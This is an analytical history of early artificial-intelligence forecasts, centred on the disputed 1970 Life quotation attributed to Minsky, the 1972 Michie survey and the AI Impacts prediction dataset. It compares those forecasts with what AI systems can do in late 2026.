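In 1961 Minsky wrote only that machines "may" surpass people. In 1967 he was firmer, writing that he was "convinced" that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. That forecast failed, since in the mid-1990s machines still could not hold an ordinary conversation or understand a children's story.

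If Darrach reported Minsky accurately, then within three years Minsky had shortened his estimate from a generation to eight years at most. He might have been encouraged by a program that Terry Winograd had recently written at his laboratory, which moved simulated coloured blocks in response to typed English. But Minsky was also working on nursery rhymes, so he knew how much ordinary language the program left out.

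Minsky had long been optimistic about hardware, which makes a short estimate from him less surprising. In a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, he discussed the IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s. He doubted that it could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but thought it might be if it had more memory. Someone who believes that existing computers may be nearly good enough will think that only the right program is missing, and that it could be written at any time.

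In a later interview on Web of Stories, Minsky recalled advising the director Stanley Kubrick, who was then preparing *2001*. He said he had expected computers in the year 2001 to speak clearly but doubted that they would understand much of what they were saying. If so, he can hardly have expected a machine to read Shakespeare by 1978. But the story fits badly with his 1967 book, because 2001 was more than a generation away. The book is better evidence of what he expected, because he published it at the time, while the story is a later recollection of a forecast that turned out to be right.

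Minsky probably did not make this forecast in the form *Life* printed, though he may well have said something that Darrach could have turned into it. Writers who want an example of his optimism can use his 1967 forecast, which he published himself and which also proved wrong.

### How the quotation changed in retelling

American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) opens with part of the 1967 sentence, then describes Minsky as "cocky enough to add" a second: "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." The magazine gave no source for the second sentence. It closely resembles a line in *Life*, where Minsky discusses what might happen if computers got control of a country's economy or defences: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

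The *Life* version has no deadline and presents becoming a pet as the fortunate outcome. The later version sets a deadline of ten years and says people will not even become pets. Running the two sentences together also makes a remark from a disputed magazine article look like part of a statement Minsky published under his own name.

*American Heritage* did not mention the *Life* article or Minsky's denial. It then quoted his 1982 admission that AI was "one of the hardest" problems science had ever taken on. The contrast between an overconfident young Minsky and a humbled older one is largely fair, since he did publish the 1967 forecast, but the altered line makes it much sharper.

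Other changes are harmless because they don't affect the deadline. *Life* printed "in from three to eight years", but *This week in The History of AI*, a blog entry on AIWS.net, drops the "from" and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". Even Muehlhauser, who went back to the original article, writes that the machine will "be able to" educate itself, where Darrach wrote "begin to".

### The verdict in 1978 and 1985

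The forecast was wrong, whoever made it, because no machine had the general intelligence of an average person in 1978. Crevier wrote that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s".

The fifteen years that the other researchers predicted were not enough either. In 1982 a writer for *Fortune* still expected that raising computer thought above "the idiot level" would take several breakthroughs and many more years. Two years later the same writer covered the boom in expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems, and pointed out that they lacked abilities people usually associate with intelligence, such as learning. Companies found some of them useful, but none came close to the machine predicted in *Life*.

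In November 2010, Minsky told PBS's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* that no machine could match the common-sense reasoning of a four- or five-year-old. By his own standard, then, the forecast was still unmet 32 years after its final deadline.

### The five abilities in late 2026

Three of the abilities on the list depend mainly on language, one is physical, and "have a fight" could be either. Machines have made very different amounts of progress on language and physical abilities.

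Leading language models can read Shakespeare in any sense that matters for this forecast. They can paraphrase a scene, explain a pun and discuss a character's motives, which many adults find difficult. Some of this may be recall, because they have trained on the plays and much commentary on them. But they can also interpret a newly written passage in Elizabethan English, which they cannot have memorised.

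Machines can tell jokes too. In 2024 the psychologists Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz found that people rated ChatGPT's jokes funnier, on average, than jokes by members of the public. In a second experiment, its satirical headlines did about as well as those from *The Onion*, whose professional writers are a higher standard than the "average human being" in the quotation.

Office politics is harder to test. It involves working out what colleagues want, making alliances and knowing what to keep quiet. The closest controlled evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and often betray one another. In November 2022 Meta reported that its program Cicero had played 40 online games against people and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Models have improved greatly since then. Office relationships last for years, so they don't require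 quite the same skill as short games, but the average employee hasn't mastered office politics either.

A language model can easily "have a fight" in the sense of a quarrel. The evidence that machines can fight physically is weaker. Humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree kickboxed in a televised tournament in Hangzhou in May 2025, but human operators controlled them, so the tournament doesn't show that a machine can fight on its own as a person can.

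Greasing a car remains the clearest gap. The job is rarer than it was in 1970 because most modern cars have sealed joints. A factory machine can grease the same part thousands of times, but an ordinary adult, after a short explanation, can get under an unfamiliar car, find the fittings, wipe off the dirt and notice that one is blocked. Although a language model can give that explanation very well, as of late 2026 no robot on general sale is known to do the whole job unaided in an ordinary garage.

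On a strict reading, the forecast is therefore still unmet 48 years after 1978, because it described one machine with all five abilities. If human-level AI means intellectual work alone, the answer is less clear. The best models can do most of the desk work that an ordinary adult could finish in a day, and much that few adults could do at all. Whether that covers "the full range" depends mostly on how much weight one gives to jobs that last for months and to learning from experience during them.

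The forecast was also wrong about the order of progress. In it, a machine would first become average at everything and then, within months, a genius. Instead, AI was proving important new theorems while people still did manual work such as greasing cars. AI systems now write much of the software behind their successors and do part of the research, which roughly fits the forecast's phrase "educate itself". But people still supervise that work, and progress from ChatGPT, released in November 2022, to research-level mathematics took years rather than months.

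## Whether the famous forecasts were typical of their time

Simon's and Minsky's forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so on their own they are poor evidence of what other researchers expected. Broader evidence comes from a dataset of public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned and AI Impacts later edited, and from a 1972 survey of computer scientists that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973.

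### Editing and coding the public predictions

MIRI, a Californian non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions. They found 257, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed those 95 in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65 and gave its reasons in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, entries that did not seem to concern general AI, and extra predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. It also removed the results of large surveys, which the original dataset had treated as single predictions, because a survey median differs too much from one person's public statement. It added some predictions too, so it must have removed more than 30.

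Some entries were removed because of how the compilers had collected them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes one case in which someone had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The original dataset included the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and left out the other two, so the recorded date depended mostly on the question.

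Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single year, which they called a median estimate. If someone gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint and rounded down. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For phrases such as "within thirty years" he had to judge whether the speaker meant a range or an end date.

AI Impacts recorded up to two dates for each statement. The "minimum probable year" (minPY) is the earliest year by which the statement implies human-level AI is more likely than not. The "maximum improbable year" (maxIY) is the latest year by which it implies human-level AI is less likely than not. Someone who says AI will arrive in about 2045 gets 2045 for both. Someone who says only that it will not be here by 2080 gets a maxIY of 2080 and no minPY.

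The *Life* quotation gave a range of 1973 to 1978, which becomes 1975 under Armstrong and Sotala's method. Under AI Impacts' method, it would naturally be coded with a maxIY of 1973 and a minPY of 1978. Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years has a minPY of 1980 but no maxIY, because he named no year in which such machines would still be unlikely. Neither method gives less weight to a doubtful attribution, so the *Life* quotation, which Minsky denied, would count as much as a forecast he published himself.

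### The six earliest predictions

AI Impacts measured how many years after each prediction its minPY fell. The median was 30 years, and predictions from before 2000 looked much like later ones. But all six predictions made before 1980 looked less than 30 years ahead, and AI Impacts put the probability of this happening by chance at 1.6%.

That figure assumes that the early predictions followed the same pattern as the rest, so each had a one in two chance of falling below the median. If they were also independent, the chance that all six fell below it is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

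The six forecasts were probably not independent. The founders knew one another and discussed these questions, and in 1961 Minsky said he believed that Simon and his colleagues shared his optimism. AI Impacts also seems to have picked out the six after noticing how short their timelines were. It says it chose 2000 as its main dividing line without conscious attention to the data, but it does not say the same about 1980. Anyone who searches a dataset for an unusual cluster has more than a 1.6% chance of finding one.

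AI Impacts does not name the six early predictions on its page. Muehlhauser, who sorted the edited dataset into groups, counted five predictions from before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists. He found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. So the sixth early prediction is probably one Moravec made in the 1970s by extrapolating the growth of computer power.

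It is unclear whether the *Life* quotation is among the other five. Armstrong and Sotala cite Darrach's article as an example of a claim that AI was imminent, so the original dataset may well have included the quotation. Under the ten-year rule, however, the edited version should contain at most one of the three forecasts credited to Minsky in 1961, 1967 and 1970. If the *Life* quotation is the one it kept, removing it leaves five predictions, and the chance rises to 1/32, or 3.1%.

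Adding Alan Turing's 1950 prediction would matter more. He expected that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. That was 50 years ahead, so it cannot be one of the six. AI Impacts could reasonably have left it out, since fooling people briefly does not require human-level AI. If it is included, six of the seven early predictions fall below the median, and the chance of at least six doing so is 6.3%. The early published forecasts were probably shorter than later ones, but the evidence is weaker than the 1.6% figure implies.

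### The 1972 survey

Michie's survey covered about ten times as many people, all of them British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Muehlhauser reads the results as showing that 27% expected computers to reach the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says 67 people answered, but Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63. Perhaps 67 took part and 63 answered this question, since Michie reported another result, on the risk of machines taking over human affairs, only for "those replying" to it. Neither total produces all three percentages after ordinary rounding, so they don't show which count is right. Michie said little about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

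The median answer in the 1972 survey was 50 years, or 2022. Grace pointed out that nearly all later surveys had medians of 30 to 40 years, so the researchers of 1972 were no more optimistic than modern ones. She added that the survey seemed to offer only five answers, so people who thought 35 years most likely may have rounded up to 50. If the middle 32% held views spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014, which is still slightly longer than the modern medians she cites.

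Predicted timelines have become shorter since she wrote. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, quotes AI Impacts as finding that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades since its 2022 survey.

No machine had the general intelligence of an adult in 2022, the median date, so everyone who answered fifty years or less was wrong, and those who said twenty years were wrong by at least three decades. The median answer was probably wrong by years rather than decades, because in late 2026 people can reasonably disagree about whether the best models have reached human level in intellectual work.

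The survey also shows why failed forecasts give a distorted picture of their time. By 1993 only the forecasts with the shortest timelines, from 27% of the participants, had failed, so a collection of failed predictions compiled then would have included only the optimists. Armstrong and Sotala compared 15 failed predictions with their whole dataset, found the two very similar, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts objects to this inference in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* because predictions with short timelines fail first, so the failures do not represent everything people predicted at the time.

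Other evidence from 1972 fits the survey. By April of that year, McCarthy was saying that machines more intelligent than people in every way might take five hundred years or only five. The earliest example of this remark that Muehlhauser found is from five years later. Michie and McCarthy were among ten researchers who met at Lake Como in 1972 to discuss the social implications of their work. According to Powell (2023), the group predicted risks but put off acting on them until machines were more capable, and their claim that it was too early to speculate was disingenuous. Researchers could therefore have reasons to sound cautious as well as optimistic.

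### Why the published forecasts were shorter

People who volunteer a prediction tend to give earlier dates than people who answer a survey. AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey results with public statements by similar people. Three of the survey dates were later than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years, one was two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts describes the gap as on the order of a decade, but as less than a decade on its page about publication bias. The surveys were all modern, so applying this result to the 1960s requires assuming that the gap was similar then.

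There are good reasons to expect such a gap. People seldom publish opinions their readers already hold, and a book about a machine ten years away is more alarming than a book about one a century away. AI Impacts also imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others have no particular reason to. Optimists are also more likely to join the field, but that would have affected Michie's survey too.

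A difference of ten years explains only part of the gap between Simon's forecast and the survey's median. Adding ten years to Simon's twenty gives thirty, which is still well short of the median, whether that is taken to be 42 years or 50.

Many early sceptics gave no date. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, notes that in the early days of computing people were very willing to say that AI was impossible, and "never" cannot be plotted on a graph of dates. He found no prediction from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away. This is partly because he entered each survey as a single median, which hid the 42% of Michie's respondents who expected to wait more than fifty years.

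The dataset is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists (5), a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s (18), and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). He gives 29 for the remaining category, which would bring the total to 75, so 29 is probably a misprint for 19. While reading for his study, he found several more forecasts that qualified for the dataset but were not in it. He suggests that searchers with different contacts might have found a fairly different set.

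Opinion may also have changed before Michie's survey. By 1972 researchers had seen sixteen years of work since Dartmouth, and the American government had given up on machine translation. The survey is strong evidence that in the early 1970s not everyone in the field still expected human-level AI within twenty years, but it is much weaker evidence about 1960, when Simon made his forecast. Nobody is known to have surveyed researchers on the question that early.

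### I. J. Good's dates

Others besides Simon and Minsky made such forecasts. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, published a series of forecasts, quoted by Muehlhauser, that gave dates. They went beyond human-level AI. Good expected that once a machine could design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over the problems of science and technology.

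| Year | What Good forecast | When he expected it | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, if one came within a century | 1979, or between about 1972 and 1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine able to design its successor, followed by an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not by the end of 2000 | 35 |
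| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

In 1962 Good argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but the human form had developed in only the last million or so. He concluded that getting from lizard to baby would be mainly a matter of expense, and that getting from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a larger one.

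Good was more careful than Simon about uncertainty. He called his dates guesses, gave ranges, and in 1959 made his estimate conditional on success within a century. But his ranges were far too narrow, and the machine he predicted did not exist by 2004, when the last range ended. His 1965 forecast is harder to fault because he said only that the event was more likely than not, and such an event can still fail to happen.

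### The sceptics of the 1960s

Claude Shannon is the most important counterexample, since he had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop. At a panel discussion in 1961 he said there was very little similarity between how computers and brains worked. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, which might be "very difficult for humans" to design. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but no spectacular results from simulated neurons without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He considered the prospect of machines becoming smarter than people and taking over to be "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

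Muehlhauser concludes that in the early 1960s Shannon did not consider human-level AI plausible within the next few decades. Shannon's caution is clearest in 1963. His other remark of 1961, about a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years, is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's conclusion. Shannon may have had a less capable robot in mind, or he may have been more hopeful on some occasions than on others.

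The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 about people and computers working as partners. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but Licklider put little trust in the estimate and added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". The Air Force date was no later than Simon's deadline, although it concerned a much narrower range of work.

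John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Laboratories, was more skeptical. He told the 1961 panel that he was no expert on computers and described what they did badly. McCarthy replied that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on obsolete practices, but Pierce said he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long. He later chaired the committee that reported on machine translation in 1966.

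Hubert Dreyfus made the most developed case, arguing in a 1965 paper that the methods then in use would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser had expected to find the paper weak, but thought it largely right and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus sometimes carelessly wrote that a task was impossible for any digital computer when he meant one programmed in the way researchers then favoured. The distinction turned out to matter, because the language models of 2026 run on digital computers but learn from examples.

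### How overconfident the founders were

Whatever the doubts about the *Life* article, Simon, Minsky and Good all published forecasts under their own names that proved far too early. Simon and Minsky were also leaders of the field, so their views influenced students and funders more than an average survey respondent's did. They also had a theory behind their optimism. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which describes the young researchers' faith that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intelligence. In 1972, 27% of the people in Michie's survey still expected human-level AI within twenty years.

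Some of the researchers later admitted to overselling. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* that when money was scarce "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Winston's admission is strong evidence that the field overpromised, but it makes the forecasts harder to interpret, because people who exaggerate to win funding may privately expect much less than they forecast.

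It is unknown how many of the forecasters' colleagues agreed with them. The vast majority of early AI publications included no forecast of human-level AI, and apart from Shannon's remarks, Muehlhauser found no clearly pessimistic forecasts by AI scientists from before 1968. Researchers who made no forecast may have doubted the famous ones, agreed with them, or lacked interest.

The evidence supports Muehlhauser's overall view that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, when some of the founders thought human-level AI might need only a couple of decades of work, but that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was. His case that they exaggerate is stronger for the *Life* quotation than for Simon's 1960 sentence.

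Muehlhauser also tried to imagine how he would have judged the field at the time. If he had studied it for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. He thinks that with more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He admits he cannot know how Dreyfus's paper would have read to someone who had not seen the next fifty years.
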